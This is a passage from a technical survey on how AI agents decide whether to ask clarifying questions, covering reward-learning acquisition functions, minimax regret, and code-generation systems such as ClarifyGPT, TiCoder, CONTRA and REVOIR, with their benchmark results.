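In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues let the designer specify in advance which reward functions count as equivalent. The designer supplies a measure of agreement that is high when two reward functions lead to similar behaviour. For each possible question, the agent considers the answers it might get and calculates how well two reward functions drawn at random from its updated belief would agree. It asks the question with the highest expected agreement. Once all the plausible reward functions lead to similar behaviour, further questions add nothing, even if the functions' parameters differ widely.

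The designer can calculate how well reward functions agree on examples from the environment where the agent will work, even if all the questions concern another environment. Ellis and colleagues tried three measures of agreement. The first is whether two reward functions predict the same answers to comparisons, the second is whether they give a set of examples similar relative scores, and the third is a distance that ignores potential shaping. They also prove that ordinary information gain about the reward's parameters is a special case of their method, in which the measure gives credit only for identifying those parameters.

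They tested the method on three tasks in which the agent learned in one domain and applied the reward in another:

- In an artificial task, 10 of the 15 features had a different distribution in the new domain.
- A robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the reward then had to work for a different model of arm.
- A program learned what makes a good comment from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied it to one on philosophy.

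The method did better than information gain in all three, by up to 85 percent. In the Reddit task, the measure based on predicted answers also did better than the measure based on relative scores on the score the latter was meant to maximise. Ellis and colleagues suspect this is because the agent plans only one question ahead. The answers came from simulated people, and about 95 percent were consistent with the true reward. The results measure how closely the learned rewards agreed with the true ones, not how well an agent acted on them, so they are weaker evidence about decisions than Lindner and colleagues' regret figures.

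A related method, which Ellis and colleagues credit to Wilde and co-authors, does use decisions directly. It looks for two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lead to much worse behaviour, finds the best behaviour under each, and asks the person to choose between those two behaviours. It scores each pair of functions by adding the regret of following the second when the first is true to the regret of the opposite mistake, then multiplying the sum by both functions' probabilities. Unlike EC², it gives more weight to mistakes that cause more regret. However, the agent has to find the best behaviour for every reward function it considers.

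### Stopping when the worst case is good enough

All these methods need probabilities. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do without them. Their agent knows only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. It considers every reward function within the bounds and picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. This *minimax regret* is

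MMR = min over policies π, max over reward functions r, of [best return under r − return of π under r].

If the chosen policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy could beat it by more than δ, whatever the true rewards are. The agent can stop asking questions when δ is small enough for the person's purposes. If δ is zero, the chosen policy is optimal under every reward function that is still possible.

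Suppose an agent has to choose one of three hotels, without randomising. Hotel A is worth between 4 and 9 points, B between 6 and 7, and C between −10 and 3. Choosing A could lose up to 3 points compared with the best choice (if A is worth 4 and B is worth 7), and so could choosing B (if A is worth 9 and B is worth 6). The agent asks, "Is A worth at least 6.5?" It should choose A if the answer is yes and B if the answer is no. Either way, it can lose at most half a point. If that is acceptable, it can book the hotel, even though it has only narrowed A's value to a 2.5-point range.

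An agent that always asked about the reward with the widest range would have begun with C, which could never be the right choice. Regan and Boutilier's rule weights each range by how often two policies use that reward, namely the agent's current choice and the rival that would beat it by the most in the worst case. No sensible policy would choose C, so an agent following this rule never asks about it.

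They tested both rules on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Their own rule reached zero minimax regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty did not affect the choice of policy. The rule that asks about the widest range had reduced the width to 15.6 percent by the end of the tests. With their own rule, the agent also found a nearly optimal policy within 50 questions, so it spent about half of its questions proving that the policy was good.

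In a second test, the agent had to divide computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of situation and action. After 200 questions, its worst-case regret was close to zero, and it had asked about only 12 percent of the combinations. An agent that maximised its worst-case payoff, instead of minimising its worst-case regret, asked about 68 percent.

Nobody would answer 100 questions about a hotel, but numbers like that make more sense for the servers, which have to run lengthy simulations to answer, or for a system that people set up once and use for years. The rule behind the guarantee ignores probability, so the agent may keep asking about a possibility that is bad but extremely unlikely, as DiRECt does with its tolerance. However, a badly estimated probability can't mislead the agent, as long as the bounds are right.

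### Waiting until a question is relevant

IDRL, AIRD and regret-based elicitation separate learning what someone wants from acting on it. In an *assistance game*, the assistant does both at once. As *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it, a user and an assistant act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, but the assistant is initially uncertain what that function is. The assistant can therefore start working and ask later. Shah and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that such an assistant will ask only questions relevant to what it has to do. According to *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one can prove that the agent has an incentive to ask each question only when it becomes relevant. In the essay's example, a baker sends a sous-chef to market for pie ingredients. A sous-chef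 who tried to learn the baker's tastes in advance might ask about figs, plums and quinces. One who waits until the market, and finds only plums and quinces for sale, needs to ask only one question.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Alice will ever face a choice in which red-eye flights matter. If the agent asks her about them now, it is certain to burden her with a question. If it waits until such a choice comes up, there is only a 10 percent chance that it will have to ask, and her answer will be just as useful. Waiting is therefore better unless interrupting her later would be more than ten times as burdensome as asking her now. If the choice comes up again, the agent can remember what she said.

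The calculation assumes that Alice will be available when the choice arises and that nothing the agent does before then depends on her answer. If the agent books flights while she is asleep, it has to ask about red-eyes in advance, as AIRD does. The incentive also exists only if the agent plans for its own future questions. An agent that can't do so may ask too early, or commit to a plan before finding out that it should have asked.

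## Running code to see whether readings differ

An agent planning a trip can only estimate how well each plan would suit each reading of a request. When the request is for a program, an agent can check directly whether the readings differ by writing a program for each one, running them all on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. If only the output matters, and the outputs match on every input the program will ever receive, any of the programs will do and asking which reading is right has no value.

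A *distinguishing input* is an input on which programs written for different readings give different outputs. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) adapts the term from state machine testing, where engineers use a "distinguishing sequence" to find out which of two states a machine is in.

Suppose an analyst tells her agent, "Find the shared elements from two lists", an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026). She may want each shared element once, or she may want to keep repeats, so that a number that appears twice in both lists appears twice in the result. To list each element once, a program can go through the first list and add each item that is in the second list but not yet in the result. To keep repeats, it can instead add every item that it finds in the second list, removing one copy from that list each time.

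| First list | Second list | Each element once | Repeats kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5, 5, 7 | 5, 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 7 | 5, 5, 9 | 5 | 5, 5 |

In the second row, the program that keeps repeats adds the first 5 and crosses off the only 5 in the second list, so it can't add another. In the third row, the second list has another 5, so the program adds a second 5 and the outputs differ. An agent that tried only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the readings agree. The agent can also use the third row to ask the analyst an easy question: "For these two lists, do you want 5, or 5 and 5?"

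### Asking when sampled programs disagree

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that relies on this comparison. A language model writes a few test inputs, and the system makes more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The model writes several programs for the request, and the system runs them all on these inputs. If the programs' outputs match on every input, ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups programs whose outputs match and gives the model one from each group. The model identifies what in the request could have caused the difference and writes questions about it. ClarifyGPT adds the answers to the request and generates a final program.

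Using GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. When ten people answered these questions, the share of problems that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt rose from 71.0 to 80.8 percent. With simulated answers, the share was 78.7 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request. In response to one request for a Python function, GPT-Engineer asked which programming language the user preferred.

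Not all of this gain comes from resolving ambiguity. The people who answered could see test cases with the expected outputs, so their answers could steer the model towards a correct program even when the request was clear.

### Choosing a test that splits the candidates

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) describes TiCoder, a Microsoft Research system that also samples programs but shows the person a test instead of a question in prose. Each test is an input with a proposed output, and the person replies that the output is right, wrong or undefined, as the square root of −4 may be for the function they want. If the reply is "right", TiCoder drops every program that gives a different output. If it is "wrong", TiCoder drops every program that gives the proposed output, and if it is "undefined", TiCoder keeps them all.

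To choose which test to show first, it runs every test on every candidate program. The score in Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, is

score = smaller group ÷ larger group,

where the two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. Suppose the agent has ten candidates for the analyst's request, and five of them keep repeats. The test "5, 5, 7 and 5, 5, 9 should give 5" splits them evenly and scores 1, so either reply removes half of them. A test that nine programs pass scores 1/9. One that all ten pass, such as "1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3", scores 0, and TiCoder shows it last. That is sensible if one of the candidates is right. If they all share the same mistake, though, a test that they all pass may be the most useful one to ask about, because the reply "wrong" would rule them all out.

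Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers judge which of five suggested programs, if any, was correct. Participants were right in 40 percent of tasks without TiCoder and in 84 percent when it gave them tests to mark as right or wrong. They also reported less mental effort with these tests and took no longer. When they had to write the expected output themselves, they were right in 64 percent of tasks, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without TiCoder.

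Users' mistakes can mislead an agent that relies on their replies. In one task, a function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed output 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. After such a reply, TiCoder discards every correct program. In a larger experiment with a simulated user that answered from a reference solution, a single test raised GPT-4-32k's success on MBPP from 67 to 82 percent. Fakhoury and colleagues treat results like this as an upper limit, since real users sometimes answer wrongly.

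In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) choose questions by their expected information gain over the candidate solutions. The model samples solutions and possible questions, and the agent works out what answer each solution implies for each question, which for code means running the programs. If n of the N candidates give a particular answer, that answer has probability n/N, and the expected information gain is the entropy of the answers. With eight candidate programs, a right-or-wrong test that splits them evenly gains 1 bit. Asking the person for the correct output on a given input gains 2 bits if the programs produce four different outputs, with two programs giving each. For right-or-wrong tests, this method ranks them in the same order as TiCoder's score, as long as no program crashes.

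The method gives every candidate solution equal weight, because the model's most likely solutions may not be the ones a particular person wants. In an animal-guessing game, equal weighting took fewer questions than weighting by the model's own probabilities. On two sets of programming problems, choosing among five proposed questions by information gain led to more accurate programs than simply having the model write a question. The difference was smaller for stronger models.

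Information gain is less misleading here than it was for the woman with eight meetings. Two programs that behave alike give the same answer to every such question, so the agent gets no credit for telling them apart. But it gets as much credit for finding a difference in rounding as for finding a difference in which files to delete. The method also doesn't determine whether the agent should ask at all. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave the problems of detecting ambiguity and deciding when to stop asking for later research.

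### Bugs and shared mistakes

ClarifyGPT's rule is reliable only if a model writes programs that behave differently when, and only when, a request has several readings. But a model can write programs that behave differently for a request with one reading, or programs that behave the same for a request with several.

Programs can disagree about a clear request because some of them have bugs. If each of ten programs independently has a 5 percent chance of a bug that shows up on the test inputs, the chance that at least one has such a bug is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The agent would then often ask about a request with only one reading. An example from the person might still help the model avoid the bug, but she would be spending her time on the model's mistake.

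Programs can also agree because the model has settled on the wrong reading. One MBPP problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the problem's tests required the largest whole number. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses the term *semantic collapse* for cases where a request has several readings but repeated samples all behave alike. Collapse is benign if the samples follow the intended reading and detrimental if they don't, but an agent can't tell which from the samples.

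In one study, three models wrote ten programs for each task in three benchmarks, and the researchers counted the tasks on which the programs all behaved alike and all failed. This happened on at least 3 percent of tasks in HumanEval, 10 to 16 percent in MBPP, and 18 to 32 percent in LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. It happened on 23 to 55 percent of tasks in versions of MBPP with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. The programs disagreed more, on average, when descriptions were unclear, so disagreement is some evidence of ambiguity, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a request is clear.

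The count can't distinguish a wrong reading from a mistake the model makes every time. On LiveCodeBench, removing information from the descriptions hardly changed the rate, so much of the collapse there probably happens because the problems are hard. The rise on MBPP, by a factor of up to 5.5, is better evidence that models settle on one reading.

Richter and Papadakis also tried ClarifyGPT's approach with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user. On the ambiguous version of MBPP, asking questions raised the share of problems solved from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still below the 75.8 percent the model solved with the original descriptions. The agent would have returned a wrong program without asking anything for 23.0 percent of the tasks. The rate of such detrimental collapse rose to 37.3 percent after one question and 48.7 percent by the end.

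The collapse figure rose because, by the end, the programs for every task behaved alike, so every unsolved task counted as a collapse. The 48.7 is 100 minus 51.3, and the rise doesn't mean the questions did harm. The questions did have a weakness, because they came from differences between the samples. If two wrong programs differed only on an empty list, the agent asked about empty lists and missed the larger mistake.

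Taking more samples is a slow way to find rare readings. If a model writes a program for another reading one time in a hundred, there is a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten samples will all miss it. The agent needs about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking that many for each of the 378 problems in their version of MBPP would cost about $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples each. Using more than one model may be a better way to get variety. Mitsui cites a benchmark called Orchid, in which two programs for an ambiguous task gave different results on 28 percent of inputs if the same model wrote both, and on 57 percent if different models did.

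### Testing one question at a time

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its agent first thinks of a question, then writes programs to see whether the answer would make a difference, so it doesn't have to wait for samples to disagree by chance.

1. The model lists questions that the request leaves open. In each round it looks for some questions with the existing list in view and for others from the request alone, and merges any that overlap. It stops after two rounds in a row add nothing new, or at a fixed limit.
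2. It writes two plausible answers to each question. Both must fit the request, and they should differ in nothing except the answer.
3. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour and questions that the request already answers. To drop a question as already answered, it has to cite the text that settles it.
4. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer, and at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers.
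5. The agent runs all six programs on every input. The output for an answer is *stable* if at least two of its three programs agree.
6. It keeps the question if the two answers have different stable outputs on at least one input.
7. It asks the questions it has kept one at a time, using each reply to decide whether the others still need asking, and stops after five at most.

For the analyst's lists, the question might be whether to keep repeats. Suppose one of the three programs that should keep them has a bug that makes it add every 5 in the first list whenever the second list contains any 5. Given 5, 5, 7 and 5, 9, it outputs two 5s, while the other five programs output one. ClarifyGPT would count this as a disagreement. CONTRA would not, because it compares the majority output of each group, and both majorities output a single 5. Given 5, 5, 7 and 5, 5, 9, the majority outputs are one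 5 and two 5s, so CONTRA keeps the question because the two readings give different results.

It would probably discard the question "Might the lists contain text as well as numbers?" Inputs valid under both answers contain only numbers, which the programs would treat the same way.

The vote greatly reduces false alarms from isolated bugs. If each program again has an independent 5 percent chance of a visible bug, there is about a 1.4 percent chance that two or more of the three programs in either group have one. Those programs would also have to produce the same wrong output to win the vote. A mistake that the model makes repeatedly can still win.

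### How well CONTRA chooses questions

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark made by deleting information from 419 LiveCodeBench tasks. Each task has one to three gaps, about 690 in all, and annotators wrote a key question and its answer for each gap. One task asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. With A = 2 and B = 3, the first gives 25 and the second gives 7. The task allows only positive whole numbers, and the two formulas give different results for all of them, so any valid input distinguishes the two readings.

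The original test covered six models. Models that wrote code well were not reliably good at clarifying requests. Extra reasoning improved the code but barely helped models find gaps in a task, and they did much worse when a task had several gaps.

For the CONTRA experiments, the researchers added 80 complete tasks, where any question counted as unnecessary. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that found a new gap, and recall is the share of all gaps that the agent found. The table shows averages across four models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ask-or-Assume uses a second agent to review whether to ask.

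| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to ask or write code | 41.61 | 19.28 | 25.30 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.02 | 23.60 | 27.32 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.59 | 28.29 | 20.37 |
| CONTRA | 45.42 | 38.01 | 41.20 |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every model. About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions revealed no new gap. That fits the worry about bugs, although some may have failed for other reasons.

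Fang and colleagues then removed parts of CONTRA, using GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36.20 | 34.56 | 35.36 |
| Without the relevance check | 31.27 | 33.91 | 32.54 |
| Without the check for answers in the request | 26.46 | 32.40 | 29.13 |
| Without running programs | 28.04 | 38.88 | 32.58 |
| Without using replies to choose questions | 20.96 | 36.72 | 26.69 |

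Without the behavioural check, the agent found more gaps, but a larger share of its questions were unnecessary. With about 690 gaps in all, the percentages imply that it asked roughly 960 questions instead of 660 and found about 30 more gaps. That is about one more gap for every ten extra questions, so leaving out the check would be worthwhile only if finding a gap were worth more than about ten times the burden of a question.

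F1 fell less when the agent stopped running programs than when it stopped checking whether the request already contained the answer. It fell furthest when the agent stopped using replies to choose its next question.

The better questions led to only slightly better programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents using CONTRA solved 57.3 percent of the incomplete tasks, compared with 56.1 percent for the best alternative. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6 and 64.0 percent. Given only a prompt to ask or write code, GPT-5.5 found 15 percent of the gaps but still solved 62.5 percent of the tasks. So in most cases, finding more gaps did not change whether the final program passed. The model may have guessed the missing detail correctly, or failed for another reason.

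CONTRA also needs much more computing than a direct prompt because every question that reaches the behavioural check requires six programs. A faster version checks a question only when the agent is about to ask it. This cut the number of questions checked by 66 to 96 percent. F1 changed by less than 2 points for three of the models but fell from 50.5 to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers also made a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that reviews the agent's choices after it has acted. In their demonstration, a developer asks for support for Brotli, a compression format, in a Python library. The agent makes the library advertise every format that another package can handle, not just Brotli. The plugin reports this choice and includes a test that distinguishes it from the narrower one, so the developer can accept or correct it. The coding cost $0.47 and the review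 $0.23.

### Building the contrast on purpose

Mitsui also starts by having a model list the points that a request leaves open. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that are supposed to differ only on that point, and proposes an input. The agent runs both programs and tries again if the outputs match. Once they differ, the person sees the input and both outputs and picks one of the outputs. The agent keeps the point, the input and the chosen output as a *decision pin*, which it uses both as an instruction for writing the real program and as a test of it.

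Suppose the request is for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius. The model may notice that nothing specifies how to handle a negative radius. It can write two throwaway programs, one that reports an error for a negative radius and one that applies the formula anyway. For a radius of 3.5, both return 179.6. For a radius of −2, the first reports an error and the second returns −33.5. Because the results differ only for −2, only that input can be used to record which behavior the person chooses.

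Ordinary tests often lack such an input. Mitsui built 40 tasks, each with one open point and two reference programs written to differ on it. Three models each wrote five sets of tests per task, 600 sets in all. Of these sets, 42.7 percent (31.0 to 49.5 percent, depending on the model) contained no test that one reference program passed and the other failed. Passing such a set does not show which reading a program follows.

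Using constructed contrasts, two models each found an input that separated the readings for 37 of the 40 open points. When they only listed the points and suggested inputs, they found 31 and 36, so the contrasts helped one model much more than the other. Mitsui counts 34 and 36 of the resulting pins as usable records of the intended decision.

Some inputs made programs produce different outputs for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity. One task didn't specify whether to count the digits of a fraction from zero or from one. The model's input produced different outputs from the two reference programs only because one had a bug and returned 16 instead of a single digit. Comparing two programs can show that they differ, but not that the difference comes from how the task was interpreted. CONTRA's vote would help if the bug were rare, but not if most of the programs in a group shared it.

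Keeping the input and rerunning it later can also reveal a change in behaviour. In one case, an agent had recorded a decision that a function should accept fractional numbers, so that an input of 3.5 gave 29.75. It also had a general rule to reject invalid input. Given twelve such rules, two models both wrote programs that rejected 3.5. Neither model noticed the conflict in five attempts at reading the rules, but running the recorded input exposed it. This was the only pair of rules in the experiments that overturned a recorded decision, so it is weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur.

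A pin worked no better as an instruction than a precise rule in prose. Its main advantage is that the agent can also run it. Mitsui didn't measure how much effort people need to choose between the results, or compare the method with TiCoder.

### Different outputs may not matter

A distinguishing input proves that two programs behave differently, but the difference may not matter to the person. The analyst's lists might contain customer numbers that never repeat. She might only want to know whether the lists overlap at all, so an extra 5 would not change the answer. Or she might easily notice the extra 5 and delete it herself.

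How much the difference matters depends on how often it arises and how much harm it does. Suppose she will run the program 100 times, and the agent is 70 percent sure that she wants each element once. One run in a hundred has a repeat in both lists, and a wrong output on that run adds 10 points of regret. If the agent guesses "once", its expected regret is 0.3 × 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 3 points. If her lists never contain repeats, the expected regret is 0, although an input that distinguishes the two readings still exists. CONTRA would keep the question in both cases, because it requires only one input on which the stable outputs differ. Like INTENT-SIM, it doesn't estimate the stakes.

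The agent also has to decide which differences in output to count. In one of Mitsui's tasks, the two reference programs reported different types of error on the chosen input. Mitsui treats all errors as the same, because the ambiguity was never about the type of error. But in another task, this meant that a program that crashed by accident counted as one that had deliberately rejected the input.

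### Matching outputs may hide a difference

If the programs give the same outputs on every input the agent tries, the readings may still differ on an input it didn't try. Suppose one valid input in ten is a distinguishing input and the agent picks seven at random. The probability that none of the seven is a distinguishing input is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. CONTRA's model has both answers available when it writes the inputs, so it should do better than random selection, but it can still miss a distinguishing input. More testing makes a missed difference less likely but can't always rule one out, because no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output.

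CONTRA can also discard a question because the generated programs are unreliable. If the three programs for one answer give three different outputs, the agent has no stable output to compare on that input. If that happens on every distinguishing input, the question fails the check even though the readings differ. A question may also fail because the model ignores the answers it was given and writes all six programs to follow its default reading. Fang and colleagues note that a failed check doesn't establish that two answers lead to the same behaviour. The extra gaps that GPT-5-mini found without the check suggest that it does wrongly discard some questions.

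The difference may also lie outside the returned value. A function that finds the smallest number in a list could sort the list in place or leave it unchanged. For the list 3, 1, 2, both versions return 1, so the agent will notice the difference only if it checks the list afterwards. If another part of the program relies on the original order, sorting the list could break it. Two programs can also return the same results while one takes a second and the other an hour.

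Some programs are hard to compare by running them. Mu and colleagues point out that ClarifyGPT is unsuited to programs that take images or files as input, and may struggle with programs that return nothing. An agent can't safely run two versions of a script that emails customers unless it has a test copy of the system that sends no email.

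## Language-model agents that estimate the value of a question

For most requests, an agent has no programs to run and compare. It can't buy both tickets to see which one suits the person, so it has to predict the results. Several recent systems use a language model to make these predictions. The model writes out what the person might want, simulates the person's answer to a question, and scores what the agent would then do.

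### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their system REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. One of the questions they gave it was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer depends on the version, because the 1947 original and later versions, including a 1973 television film and a 1994 remake, had different actors.

1. The model lists up to five readings, such as the different versions of the film.
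2. It scores from 0 to 10 how well each reading fits the conversation so far. Dividing each score by the total gives the reading's weight, which serves as the agent's belief.
3. It writes an answer and scores how well that answer would serve a person who meant each reading. The weighted average of these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 and minus any cost, is the value of acting now.
4. It writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each reading, it plays a user who has that reading in mind and writes a reply.
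5. After each simulated reply, it reweights the readings, writes a new answer and scores it. The average over the replies, minus any cost, is the value of asking.
6. The agent asks the best of the five questions if asking has a higher value than acting. Otherwise it answers.

Suppose the weights are 60 percent for the 1947 film, 30 percent for the remake and 10 percent for the television film. Answering "Edmund Gwenn", the actor in the original, is worth 0.6. Asking which version the user means always leads to a right answer, so it is worth 1 before any penalty for asking. If the agent could instead list all three actors and score 0.9 under every reading, asking would add only 0.1.

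The penalty for a message depends on its length. The user sets how many words she is willing to read and to write per message. The penalty is zero up to the limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. The simulation also uses computing power. With a small model, REVOIR's least compute-intensive setting used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary prompt.

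### Errors in the estimate

Nearly every number in the calculation depends on the model's judgement. If the user means a version of the film that the model didn't list, no simulated user will mention it. The agent may then answer at once, even though a question would have revealed the missing version.

The weights aren't reliable probabilities. The model gives 10 to a reading that the whole conversation supports and 5 to one it neither supports nor contradicts. If one of five readings scores 10 and the other four score 5 each, its weight is 10/30, or a third, even if nine in ten people who ask the user's question mean it that way. Weights that are too even make acting look riskier, and asking more valuable, than they are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text because typos and length affect them too much.

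The scoring also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. REVOIR has no reference answer when it decides whether to ask, so the model rates only whether the answer addresses a given reading of the question. If the model would name the wrong actor for the 1973 version, it may still give that answer the top score and conclude that asking would help.

Simulated replies may also be too clear. The model simulates a user who knows exactly what she meant, but a real user might not know, or might not understand the question. If she could answer only half the time, and the agent learned nothing when she couldn't, the question would be worth half the estimate.

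An agent can also mistakenly assign a positive value to a question that can't change its action. The proof that such a question is worth nothing assumes that the agent's revised beliefs average out to its present belief. A language model that judges the probabilities afresh after each simulated reply may violate this assumption. In the flight booking, suppose the agent considers asking what "morning" means, and the longer conversation makes the model raise the probability of the nearer Friday from 70 to 80 percent after either reply. The value of acting then appears to rise from 7 to 8, so the useless question appears to be worth 1. The agent can avoid this error by comparing its new best action with its old one under the same revised belief. Here both actions are booking the same flight, so the gain is 0.

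Choosing the highest of several estimates adds a further bias. Suppose five questions all have zero value, and each estimate of that value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the five estimates will average about 0.12. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR chose among five questions but wrote only one answer, so this error would have favoured asking.

### REVOIR, REIGN and entropy thresholds

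Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with the conditions that would settle its meaning. GPT-4o-mini played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. To test whether valuing the answer works better than valuing the information, they compared REVOIR with REIGN, the same system driven by information gain. A third agent used the same readings and weights but kept asking until its entropy fell below a threshold tuned for each model.

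The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when the agent's first answer is final. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action. The numbers after REVOIR and REIGN are the word limits for the agent and the user.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, 100 and 50 words | 1.94 | 0.537 |
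| REIGN, 100 and 50 words | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, 400 and 200 words | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, 400 and 200 words | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 |

The usable part of the scale is narrow, so these differences are larger than they look. A model that was given the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. With the tight word limits, REVOIR closed about a third of the gap between answering directly and that score, and REIGN closed a quarter with the same number of questions. With the loose limits, REIGN asked three or four more questions than REVOIR and still did worse, as one would expect if some of its questions distinguished between readings without improving the answer.

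REVOIR's advantage over ReAct was smaller. In a middle setting, it scored 0.544 with 3.95 questions, almost the same as ReAct. An agent that sampled ReAct 20 times and had a judge pick the best response scored highest, at 0.564, but used more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR did in its highest-token setting. So on this model, REVOIR's main benefit was doing nearly as well as ReAct with half as many questions.

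With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct answers than ReAct. REIGN and the entropy threshold came close to REVOIR in correctness, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer didn't make ReAct better at deciding when to ask. Above the lowest reasoning setting, ReAct asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to write its answer.

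Sometimes listing several answers was better than asking a question. When allowed more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the question-asking methods. Asked about Santa, it listed four versions of the film with their actors. The judge didn't penalise length, so such a list could satisfy several readings of the question. Some users would find it tedious, but an agent that never considers a list will overestimate the value of asking. REVOIR can easily make this mistake when it writes only one answer.

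In these results, each question REVOIR asked in the tight setting raised correctness by about 0.02 compared with answering directly. If a user would accept an interruption only for a gain of at least 0.05, REVOIR should have answered immediately.

### A cook who doesn't know the household

The second test was ADAPT, a text-based simulation in which an agent prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the finished meal satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues represented the agent's beliefs either as six complete profiles of what the person might like or as a separate probability for each preference. They also tried giving the model other people's preferences as examples. The following results are for Llama-3.1-70B, with people who were not among the examples.

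| Method | Preferences satisfied (%) | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6 | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8 | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles | 33.0 | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles, with examples | 50.2 | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Always asking | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| Knowing all the preferences | 65.5 | 0 |

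Reflection-DPO is a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this setting. REVOIR did better without any training and asked about a fifth as many questions. When the person's own profile was among the examples in the prompt, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of preferences, compared with 44.1 percent for Reflection-DPO. People whose profiles were not in the prompt are a fairer test, and for them REVOIR satisfied 56.0 percent.

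The rule for deciding whether to ask is the same in all four REVOIR rows, so it can't explain the differences between them. With complete profiles and no examples, the agent did no better than ReAct. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences have 1,024 combinations, and six profiles can cover very few of them. Using a separate probability for each preference avoids that problem, and the examples show the model what people's preferences tend to look like. ADAPT had no version of REIGN for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from valuing questions by their effect on the meal.

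### Letting the user correct the result

An agent can also find out what someone wants by doing the task and seeing whether they object. Suppose a woman asks for a letter in Portuguese, and the agent is 70 percent sure she wants Brazilian Portuguese. The right translation scores 10 points. Asking her first subtracts 1 point, and having to be corrected subtracts 2, because she has to read part of the wrong translation. If the agent asks, it scores 9. If it translates the letter into Brazilian Portuguese without asking, it has a 30 percent chance of losing 2 points, so it scores 9.4 on average.

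Acting first is better here because asking always deducts points, but a correction is needed only when the agent is wrong. In general, if she will notice every mistake and the agent can fully repair it, the agent should act first whenever the chance of a mistake multiplied by the points deducted for a correction is less than the points deducted for a question. If a correction deducted 5 points in this example, the agent should ask. It should also ask if she can't read Portuguese, because she might send the wrong version without noticing, and acting first would then score only 7.

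REVOIR adds the expected value of a later correction to the value of acting. To estimate it, REVOIR simulates how a user with each reading would correct the answer, scores the answer it would give next, subtracts a penalty for the correction, and multiplies the result by the chance that a correction will come. To save computing, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set that chance to 1 minus the probability of the most likely reading. With five equally likely readings, the agent assigns an 80 percent chance to a correction, whatever answer it gives.

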